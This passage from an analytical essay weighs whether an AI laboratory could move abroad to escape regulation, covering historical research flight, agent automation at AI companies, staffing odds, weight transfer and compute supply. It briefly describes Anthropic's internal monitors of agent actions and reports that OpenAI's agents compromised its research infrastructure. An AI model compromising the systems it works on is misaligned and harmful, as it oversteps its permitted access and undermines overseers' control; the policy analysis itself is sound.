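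From about 2007, the number of papers rose sharply in the states that had started funding early and fell in the states that never did. California produced 30% of the papers and Massachusetts 12%. So research shifted away from places that would not fund it, but much of the shift was within the United States.

### The part that went abroad

Some work moved abroad while the American scientists stayed. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, but this is weak evidence alone because international collaboration was growing everywhere. The choice of partners is stronger evidence. Between 2002 and 2010, Americans in this field worked with co-authors from countries with flexible research policies 3.9 times as often as with co-authors from countries with restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields. Furman and colleagues found that papers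 with both American and foreign authors dropped in 2001 but then showed no further effect of the policy, while papers by Americans alone fell much more.

A list of authors does not show who did which experiment or where. The best clue comes from a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which Vakili and colleagues discuss. Moon and Cho looked separately at *derivation*, the creation of new cell lines from embryos, which the federal government most clearly refused to fund. American performance in derivation was about 6% lower than in the field as a whole, and American collaboration with flexible countries disproportionately involved derivation. This pattern is consistent with offshoring, in which foreign partners would do the restricted step and Americans much of the rest. But derivation made up less than a tenth of the papers, so little research was involved.

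The restriction also seems to have encouraged growth elsewhere. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told Dominique McMahon, who was writing a thesis on regenerative medicine, that American reluctance gave their countries a chance in the field. Israel and Singapore each produced 4% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but about 1% in the comparison fields. Neither country owed its position entirely to Bush's policy, though. Scientists in both were working with the field's pioneers before 2001, and Furman and colleagues note that few governments changed their policies radically because of the American decision.

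The stem-cell case therefore supports the claim that restrictions cause little emigration, but it is weaker evidence that scientists stayed because they were attached to home. American scientists could stay without giving up the research because donors, and later states, paid for much of what the federal government would not. Collaboration also allowed them to continue without leaving. A nationwide ban would have been a harder test, because private money could not have kept the research going, and more scientists might have left, as Pedersen did.

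### A month at Porton Down

An earlier American restriction did send scientists abroad, but only for a month. In the 1970s biologists learned to cut out pieces of DNA and insert them into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The NIH issued safety rules in June 1976, after a two-year moratorium that scientists had imposed on themselves. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, describes the rules' scale from P1, which required little change to normal laboratory practice, to P4, which applied to dangerous or human genetic material and required the equivalent of a military biowarfare laboratory.

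Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to make bacteria produce human insulin, which would have given people with diabetes a cheaper supply. They began with rat insulin, which required only a P3 laboratory. Harvard was still building one, so they used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's for about a year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978). The human gene required a P4 laboratory, which had stricter containment.

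In August 1978 Gilbert took a group of students and postdocs to Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls that they flew over with their materials, "essentially a laboratory in a kit", and rented a car there. They changed all their clothes and showered on the way in and out, and had gas masks ready in case they had to sterilise the whole laboratory.

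They planned to take RNA from a human tumour that made insulin, copy it into DNA, and use a piece of the very similar rat gene to find the copy they wanted. After a month they thought they had the human gene. Back in America they found they had isolated the rat gene again. Gilbert explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert* that the glass plates they had brought still carried traces from earlier experiments.

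The researchers could have made the same mistake with dirty glassware at Harvard, but there they could have cleaned it and tried again. At Porton Down they had a month, and they found the error only after leaving the laboratory where they could do the work. Chira (1978) reported in Harvard's student newspaper, in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, that they planned to return to England in January with clean glassware.

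Chira also says that the experiment was possible only in Britain because regulations there were less stringent. Gilbert himself puts more weight on access to a P4 laboratory. If he is right, the team went abroad mainly to use an existing facility. The people and materials were easy to move for a month, and the team had little reason to stay afterward, since only a few of the projects in Gilbert's large laboratory involved insulin.

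In the same month, Genentech, a small Californian company, got bacteria to make human insulin without leaving the country. Its scientists used genes they had built chemically, while Gilbert's group was copying natural ones and faced more legal restrictions, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. Stern gives most of the credit to the company's focus on a single commercial goal, so the rules may explain only part of Harvard's defeat. Still, building the genes let Genentech avoid the problem that had sent Gilbert to England. Stem-cell scientists gained a similar option in 2006, when Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka found a way to give specialised adult cells some of the abilities of embryonic ones. They worked in Japan, one of the countries that restricted embryo research.

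## How few people can AI research run on?

Walter Gilbert took students and postdocs to Porton Down because somebody had to handle the samples. AI research has no samples, and the third premise of the argument for more flight is that agents will do nearly all the other work too. By late 2026 agents were doing much of the work at the leading AI companies, but people still chose the projects and judged the results.

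### How much agents do now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed figures in September 2026. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale starts at AL0, where people work without AI. At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, where the AI needs no human.

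Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels, so the grading may have been too generous to Claude. Written records also tend to miss the human part of research, such as two people deciding over lunch to drop a project.

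Even if the 26% is exactly right, it does not mean that a quarter of the staff could leave. Suppose that supervising an AL4 task takes a tenth of the time that doing it would take, that an AL3 task takes half the time, and that everything else takes as long as it always did. (These fractions are invented, and the calculation treats Anthropic's percentages as shares of working time.) With 26% of the work at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% below, the same research needs

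0.26 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.45

of the original staff. If all the work reached AL4, a laboratory of 1,000 people would still need 100 of them. To get down to ten, each supervisor could spend only a hundredth of the time that the task once took, which is closer to glancing at a result than to supervising.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Before June, total agent running time had been lower than total human working time.

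eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a good one, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI has three extra researchers for each real one.

OpenAI's data on human help are more useful here. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of cases. This figure covers about six months in which the agents were improving, so the share may have been lower by the end. But it leaves out failed tasks, which a laboratory with hardly any staff would have to deal with too.

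The most independent evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff between August and October. They concluded that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, according to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular. But Anthropic's researchers were using the models mainly as assistants, and progress did not yet depend on work the models did entirely by themselves.

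Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, partly to avoid giving competitors a roadmap, and that this makes METR's work harder to check. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, had said that public evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. METR's access improves on that, but Anthropic still decided what the public could see.

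### What happens when agents work alone

A speed-up among assisted researchers does not show what the agents would achieve if most of the researchers were gone. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central questions of AI papers that two groups of scientists had written but not yet published, so the agent could not look up the answers online. The scientists, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

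The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. They did all of the engineering, which included debugging rented machines that kept crashing, running hundreds of experiments and checks, and sending drafts to automated reviewing services by browser and email. This went better than most of the collaborators had predicted. Before the trial, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

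The research itself was bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, close to those the human authors had first tried, but dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Neither spent even half of its model budget. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their claims but kept the same design.

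Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways, so the failure was not limited to one model. Both companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

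A more serious doubt is whether AI companies need this kind of research very often. Much of their work is raising or lowering a known number, such as making a model cheaper to train without making it worse, and agents are very good at that. In a 2026 policy report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) cites an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement and two human researchers achieved 23%. Each side had five to seven days. IFP calls the project open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues list what appears to be the same experiment among the verifiable tasks, because a program could score every attempt. They say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a score.

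The number of people needed depends heavily on where progress comes from. If most of it comes from improving scores, a few people could choose the scores, start the agents and wait. If it depends on noticing that a score is the wrong one to improve, or that a week's results are worthless, the laboratory needs people who can spot these problems. Both are presumably true to some extent, and the first seems more plausible for a laboratory catching up with known methods than for one at the frontier.

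The companies expect to need people for less and less of their research. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have indicated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, while a simple forecasting model from METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing for Anthropic's public share offering, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", so that AI improves AI. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Because Anthropic is selling shares, it has an incentive to make the plan sound achievable, though it also has legal reasons not to make it up.

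### Who is left?

Automation has not made Anthropic smaller. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve months. Total revenue for that period was about $35 billion, with $33 billion from the first nine months of 2026 and about $2 billion from the last quarter of 2025, based on the full-year figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. This implies about 5,300 employees, though the current number is higher if the company used its average headcount over the year. The same method gives roughly 1,800 to 2,100 employees a year earlier.

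So the staff grew to between two and a half and three times its size in the year that Claude went from leading almost none of the research to leading a quarter of it. These figures do not support the idea that a company with good agents already has few people to move. They do not refute the third premise either, because revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same period, and many of the new people must be selling the product, supporting customers or negotiating for data centres. A laboratory that had fled abroad to do forbidden research might have no customers and could manage without those staff.

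Anthropic expects small companies to become very productive. In one of the scenarios it published in June, 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with humans still setting the direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic sees itself on this path. But people at the company were already unable to review code as fast as Claude wrote it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when only part of a process gets faster, the rest limits how much the whole can speed up. If human review makes up 5% of the original work and never gets faster, the whole process can speed up by at most a factor of 20, however many agents write the code.

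The hardest people to do without are probably those who decide what to try and can tell whether it worked. At OpenAI, such people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that the company's agents produced. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, one experienced researcher checking the agent's work for an hour on the second day might have made a large difference, for instance by telling it to try its best idea again on real data. Nobody tested this guess, but if it is right, one person with good judgement could direct many agents, and a laboratory with a handful of such people could get a lot done.

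But it also means the people who remain are unusually hard to replace. Waldinger found that German departments suffered most from losing their most eminent scientists. Agents take over the parts of research that many people can do, so the people still on the payroll are, on average, more like those eminent scientists than like the economists whom the Department of Agriculture managed to replace in Kansas City.

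The technicians who replace failed chips and cables have to live near the data centre, so they are hired locally wherever it is. If a laboratory rents its compute, the provider supplies the technicians as part of the contract. Agents seem to be taking over much of the software support. OpenAI reports that its agents excel at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

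Those office hours are a fairly direct sign that tacit knowledge is passing into software, which makes them more relevant to relocation than I would have expected.

Newcomers used to learn from colleagues why a training run keeps stalling, but they can now ask an agent. A laboratory that copies its model abroad may take some of this know-how with it, which would let it train replacement staff faster than the two agencies in Kansas City did.

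Security also needs fewer people than the number of agents suggests, at least in a quiet week. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks each action in advance and blocks about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the records afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of these reach a human, few enough for a small team to read.

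But a laboratory may need more people in an emergency than in a quiet week. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down its model-training service, then restored it with heavy restrictions, and its teams had to rebuild their workflows around those restrictions. A laboratory with ten people could probably run its agents on most days but be unable to handle an incident like that. It could accept the risk, and a laboratory that had moved abroad to avoid safety rules might be more willing than most to do so.

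Finally, someone needs the authority to sign contracts and spend money. At Anthropic, very few people have it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held through a company that the seven co-founders organised, which will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Anthropic could not replace the co-founders by hiring, but they could vote for a relocation without moving themselves. The official head office would not prevent a move either, because according to Mint it is a mail drop in downtown San Francisco.

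### Any five people, or these five?

Whether a small staff makes a move easier depends on whether the people in it are interchangeable. Suppose a laboratory wants to continue abroad, twenty people know how to run it, and each has a 25% chance of agreeing to go. That is roughly the share who did not decline the move to Kansas City, and it serves here only as an illustration. If any five of the twenty can do the job, and they decide independently, the chance of getting at least five is

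1 − Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(20−*k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.59.

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of twenty, so the sum is the chance that four or fewer agree. If the laboratory instead needs five particular people, the chance that all five agree is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A laboratory that can run on any five of the twenty is about 600 times as likely to be able to move.

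| What the laboratory needs | Chance that each person agrees | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 20 | 25% | 59% |
| Any 3 of 20, with 2 hired abroad | 25% | 91% |
| 5 particular people | 25% | 0.1% |
| 3 particular people, with 2 hired abroad | 25% | 1.6% |
| 5 particular people, better paid | 60% | 8% |
| 5 particular people, paid much more | 90% | 59% |

*Illustrative figures, assuming independent decisions.*

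Hiring at the destination helps in both cases, but a laboratory that depends on particular people still has very poor odds. To match the interchangeable group's 59% odds, the laboratory would have to raise each person's chance of agreeing from 25% to 90%.

Money might persuade some of them to move. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. Paying twenty people $100 million each to move would cost $2 billion, or about 0.2% of that. No employer could pay thousands of staff that much, so it helps that only a few people would have to move. But the most important people may already be rich. Each of Anthropic's founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the public offering, and someone with that much money and a child in high school might not move for another $100 million.

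The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. If all twenty followed the same leader, either everyone would go or nobody would, and the chance would be 25% whether the laboratory needed any five people or five particular ones. Small groups of colleagues who have worked together for years probably fall somewhere between independence and following one leader. A close-knit team is therefore a great advantage to a laboratory that depends on particular people, because the chance that five friends who share a low opinion of the law will leave together is well above 0.1%.

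The number of people available relative to the number needed also matters. If each person has a 25% chance of agreeing, a laboratory that needs any 50 of 200 people has a slightly better than even chance of getting them, which is no better than if it needed 5 of 20. But if agents reduce the number needed from 50 to 5 while 200 people still know the work, the laboratory is almost certain to find five. This might describe the first years of automation, when companies still employ many researchers who understand the whole process. Later, if companies stop training junior researchers because agents do their jobs, the pool could shrink to the few who are left.

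These odds would not matter if the law let the five supervise from home while the agents ran abroad, because the research would then move offshore anyway.

### Research that needs a bench

Most sciences cannot be done entirely on a computer, and the people in them use AI differently. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, another Chinese news report, published by IT之家, describes Anthropic's analysis of 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. Collecting data takes up 28.6% of researchers' working time but accounts for 11.5% of the sessions, while writing and communication take up 16% of the time and account for 32% of the sessions. Specialists in AI and machine learning are 1.2% of the world's researchers but produced 15.2% of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Use was relatively low in health care and in laboratory-based physical sciences.

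One session may save a minute or a month, so the share of sessions does not measure the share of work. Still, the gap is about what one would expect if much of science consists of feeding cells, preparing samples and visiting patients. Generating ideas and hypotheses was also under-represented, at 4.2% of sessions against 7.1% of working time, so AI has not taken over much of even the part of bench science that requires no physical work.

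Carl Shulman suggested that AI could supply the skill while people do the manual work. A laboratory could then hire untrained workers wherever it moved. Hong and colleagues came close to testing this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to perform a series of biology procedures in a real laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the others, which is about four people and five people respectively, with groups of about equal size.

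The trial found no evidence that the models enabled novices to do technicians' work. But so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026. The trial also tested whether beginners could do without training. A relocated laboratory could instead hire experienced technicians and use AI only to explain what was peculiar to its own methods, which is easier for the AI and probably more realistic.

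Robots could take over some of the manual work, especially procedures that a laboratory repeats thousands of times, such as moving small amounts of liquid between plates. People still have to stock the machines, clear jams and deal with samples that do not behave as expected. Remote control lets the scientist work from somewhere else. If Porton Down had been a robotic laboratory, Gilbert's group could have sent it a protocol and stayed at Harvard, provided the protocol contained everything the group knew about making the experiment work.

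A restricted laboratory could use such a facility abroad if one already existed and its owners were willing. If the laboratory had to build one, it would need fewer reluctant scientists to move, but somebody would have to buy, ship, install and calibrate the machines. AI-run research involves a similar trade-off on a much larger scale, because the few people it still needs can't do the research without the chips and power to run their agents.

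## What would have to move, and how long would it take?

The quickest part of an AI laboratory to move is the model, because it is a file. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, which is another name for weights. At one byte each they take up 1.05 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying them abroad takes

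(1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 840 seconds,

or 14 minutes.

A laboratory that wants to continue training the model needs a larger file called a checkpoint, which includes a more precise copy of each weight and the running averages used to calculate the next adjustment. A checkpoint takes up 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, depending on the software, or 12.6 to 16.8 terabytes for this model. Copying it takes about 3 to 4 hours, or 28 to 37 hours on a link a tenth as fast.

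The other files take longer to send, though not by enough to matter much. A laboratory's code is tiny. If its training text is 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at four bytes each, it comes to 120 terabytes and takes about 27 hours. Video and the records of past experiments can be much larger. A petabyte (1,000 terabytes) takes nine days and ten petabytes take three months, but a laboratory with that much data would probably lease several links or send the drives by air. If no government blocks the transfer, all the information could be abroad within a few weeks.

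Copying a model and its code leaves the originals in place, so a laboratory can keep working at home until the new site is ready. But the new site won't have the customers whose complaints showed where the model failed, and it may not have the right to use data that the laboratory had licensed. Code tuned for one make of chip may run badly on another.

A copied model also becomes less valuable over time. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive. One measure of the lost value is the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch, which falls to about a third of its previous level each year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At that rate, somebody without the copy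 could match it after two years with about a ninth of the original compute. A copied model therefore gives a relocated laboratory a large head start only if the laboratory finds chips fairly soon.

### Why AI-run research needs chips twice

An AI agent uses chips while it reads earlier results and writes code, and the training runs it starts as experiments use additional chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the *inference compute* that runs the agents and the *experimental compute* that runs their experiments as separate inputs to research.

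An AI laboratory staffed by people needs chips only to run experiments. When agents replace the people, the laboratory has fewer employees to relocate, but it must also find chips to run the agents.

Experiments have been the larger use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for training that did not directly feed into a released product. They found no data on what laboratories spend on inference, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, and it could have ended anywhere from a fraction of a percent to most of the total.

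The agents and the experiments need not be in the same country. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that models take orders of magnitude longer to process a request than data takes to cross the globe, so a data centre's distance from its users matters surprisingly little. A supervisor in London would hardly notice whether the agents were running in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

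### Renting

A laboratory can get compute abroad by renting it, by bringing its own chips or by building a data centre. The right choice depends mostly on how much it needs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates, based on evidence up to 2025:

| Way to get compute | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
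| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |

For small reservations, Google Cloud needed six hours' to three days' notice, and Amazon rented out up to 512 chips for two weeks at first, with extensions later. A customer could typically get hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months.

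At the other end is a site like Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw 946 megawatts and is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for comparing data centres. The site has cost $35.8 billion so far, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. By November, the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so their order could easily be wrong.

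There may not be enough compute outside the United States to rent the equivalent of a site this size. Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. *Compute Forecast*, from the European AI scenario project Europe 2031, puts China's share lower, at around 11% of capacity measured by power and 5% by computing performance. That leaves between 10% and 20% for all other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total equal to 17.1 million H100s, so those countries would have between 1.7 and 3.4 million.

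Colossus 2 alone would then equal a third to two-thirds of everything outside the United States and China. This somewhat overstates its share, because the world total is older than the estimate for Colossus 2 and had been growing 3.3-fold a year. But a separate comparison by Phillips-Robins and colleagues gives a similar result for Europe, where all the major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Most of the foreign chips must also already be in use, so a newcomer could rent only a small share of them at short notice.

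Frontier companies do rent from competitors, as Anthropic has done with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 since June 2026. So a laboratory could rent a very large site abroad if somebody had already built one and was willing to share it. But the owner might well be American, which might put off a laboratory that was moving to escape American rules. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

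### Bringing the chips

A laboratory that already owns chips could ship them. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a frontier company would have to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often deal in batches of a few thousand. The essay is mainly about whether the US government would allow such a move, but moving that many chips would be difficult even with permission. The company also couldn't use the chips until it had a building with enough power and cooling.

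Shipping the computing equipment would still save money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that chips and other computing equipment make up about 70% to 80% of a data centre's capital cost. For a site like Colossus 2, the laboratory would avoid spending $25 billion to $29 billion again. But companies replace this equipment every three to six years, so chips stored for two years while builders finished the new site would lose between a third and two-thirds of their useful life. A laboratory would do better to keep using them at the old site and ship them when the new one is ready.

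New chips take longer to arrive. Epoch AI's six-month figure is for orders of tens of thousands of chips, such as an expansion by Meta that added 10,000. An order of several hundred thousand would presumably take longer, especially since Europe 2031 describes the supply chain as already near maximum capacity.

There are also hardly any alternative suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A laboratory that lost access to TSMC's chips might have to wait for a new advanced factory, which Epoch AI estimates takes four to five years to build.

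### Building a new site

SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 quickly. Satellite images show workers clearing land at the end of February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts by mid-October and 946 by mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after work started. The company put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, where Epoch AI suggests it may have expected quicker approval. This was a small relocation to escape regulation, in which only the power plant had to move.

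Most projects take longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a 100-megawatt data centre takes from approval to its first operation, using completed and announced projects:

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The figures count from when the developer has its main permits and a confirmed source of power, so they exclude site selection and early planning. They also exclude the time from first operation to full capacity, which is about another year. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, while Colt, another American company, took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100-megawatt data centre.

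Electricity causes the longest delays. New data centres wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany, five to seven in the United Kingdom and up to ten in the Netherlands. The estimates in the table are shorter because they average sites that wait for the grid with sites that generate their own power at first, usually by burning gas. Generating power on site can save a year or more. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028, and large transformers in North America take more than two years on average to arrive.

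In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. This counts against the Inference Magazine essay's prediction that electricity prices would help decide where AI-run science settles. It suggests that a laboratory should care more about how soon it can switch on its chips than about the price of electricity. The model rests on many contestable assumptions about revenue, but the ranking seems plausible because the chips cost far more than the power they use.

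The estimate for the Emirates, the fastest foreign location in the comparison, ignores the recent war between the United States and Iran. Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's planned data centre there. In the paper's scenarios, a short war delays construction by six months and a prolonged one by a year.

A laboratory could save time by taking over a project someone else had begun. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced large projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Many of these sites may open late or never, but if even one had a finished building with power, the wait would be much shorter. Epoch AI assumes that the interior work, racks and network normally take 150 days, from a completed roof to first operation.

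A laboratory that starts from bare land has to catch up with data centres that keep growing while it builds. In mid-2024 the leading data centre had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Two years later Colossus 2 had eleven times as much. A laboratory that spent those two years building a copy of the 2024 leader would have opened with less than a tenth of its largest rival's computing power.

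### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

If a laboratory that moved abroad could get only a tenth of the compute it had before, it might compensate with more or better research labour. Researchers can design experiments more carefully, try ideas on small models first and drop bad ideas sooner, but they still eventually have to run experiments, which takes compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this trade-off. They assume that research effort *F* depends on research compute *K* and labour *L* as follows:

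*F* = [γ*K*^*r* + (1 − γ)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number γ sets the weight of compute relative to labour. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any loss of compute. If it is below 1, the amount of compute limits output, however much labour is added. At exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

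They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company trying to keep costs down buys more compute per researcher, and the size of that response gives σ. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean labour replaces compute quite easily.

Then they replaced *K* with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, because a realistic test of a new idea takes more compute as those models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

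The estimates differ so much because compute became far cheaper relative to wages while an experiment at full scale became more expensive. The second version seems closer to how a frontier laboratory works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much compute each company spent on research, so they applied a press report's figure for OpenAI in 2024, a 1 to 3 ratio of research to training compute, to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate closer to 9 to 1 for the same company and year, perhaps because it counts more kinds of training as research. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

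Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of when AI can take over from human researchers, leaves the limits set by experimental compute to later work.

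Even without a good estimate, the formula helps compare a human-staffed AI laboratory with an AI-run one. Suppose that each moves abroad with a tenth of its former compute, and that γ is 0.5 when both inputs are at their old level. The human-staffed laboratory brings all its researchers. In the AI-run laboratory, all the research is done by agents, which also need chips, so its labour falls along with its compute.

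| σ | Research effort left, human-staffed | Research effort left, AI-run | Human researchers needed to restore the old effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 10% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | 10% | no number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | no number is enough |

*Calculated from Whitfill and Wu's formula.*

The AI-run laboratory keeps 10% of its effort whatever σ is, because in this formula a tenth of every input produces a tenth of the effort. So AI-run research is at least as sensitive to a loss of chips as human research, and probably more so.

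This would slow the research programme as a whole by less than a factor of ten, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu account for this by raising effort to a power λ of at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a tenth of the effort would still produce 32% of the progress. The laboratory could also wait for better methods. If the compute needed for a given quality falls to a third of its previous level each year, a laboratory with a tenth of the chips could train today's models about two years later than it could have with all of them. It would need to invent those methods or learn them from others, and Cunningham and colleagues note that such progress has historically depended on ever more compute.

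A laboratory that does not try to match the frontier is in a better position. The version of the formula with full-scale experiments uses compute relative to the size of the laboratory's own models. A project with models a hundredth the size needs about a hundredth of the compute for each experiment.

### Training across distant sites

If no country has a large enough site to spare, a laboratory might combine several smaller ones. Much of AI research is easy to divide this way, because agents and hundreds of small experiments can run on separate clusters and only have to exchange code and results. A single large training run is harder to split across sites.

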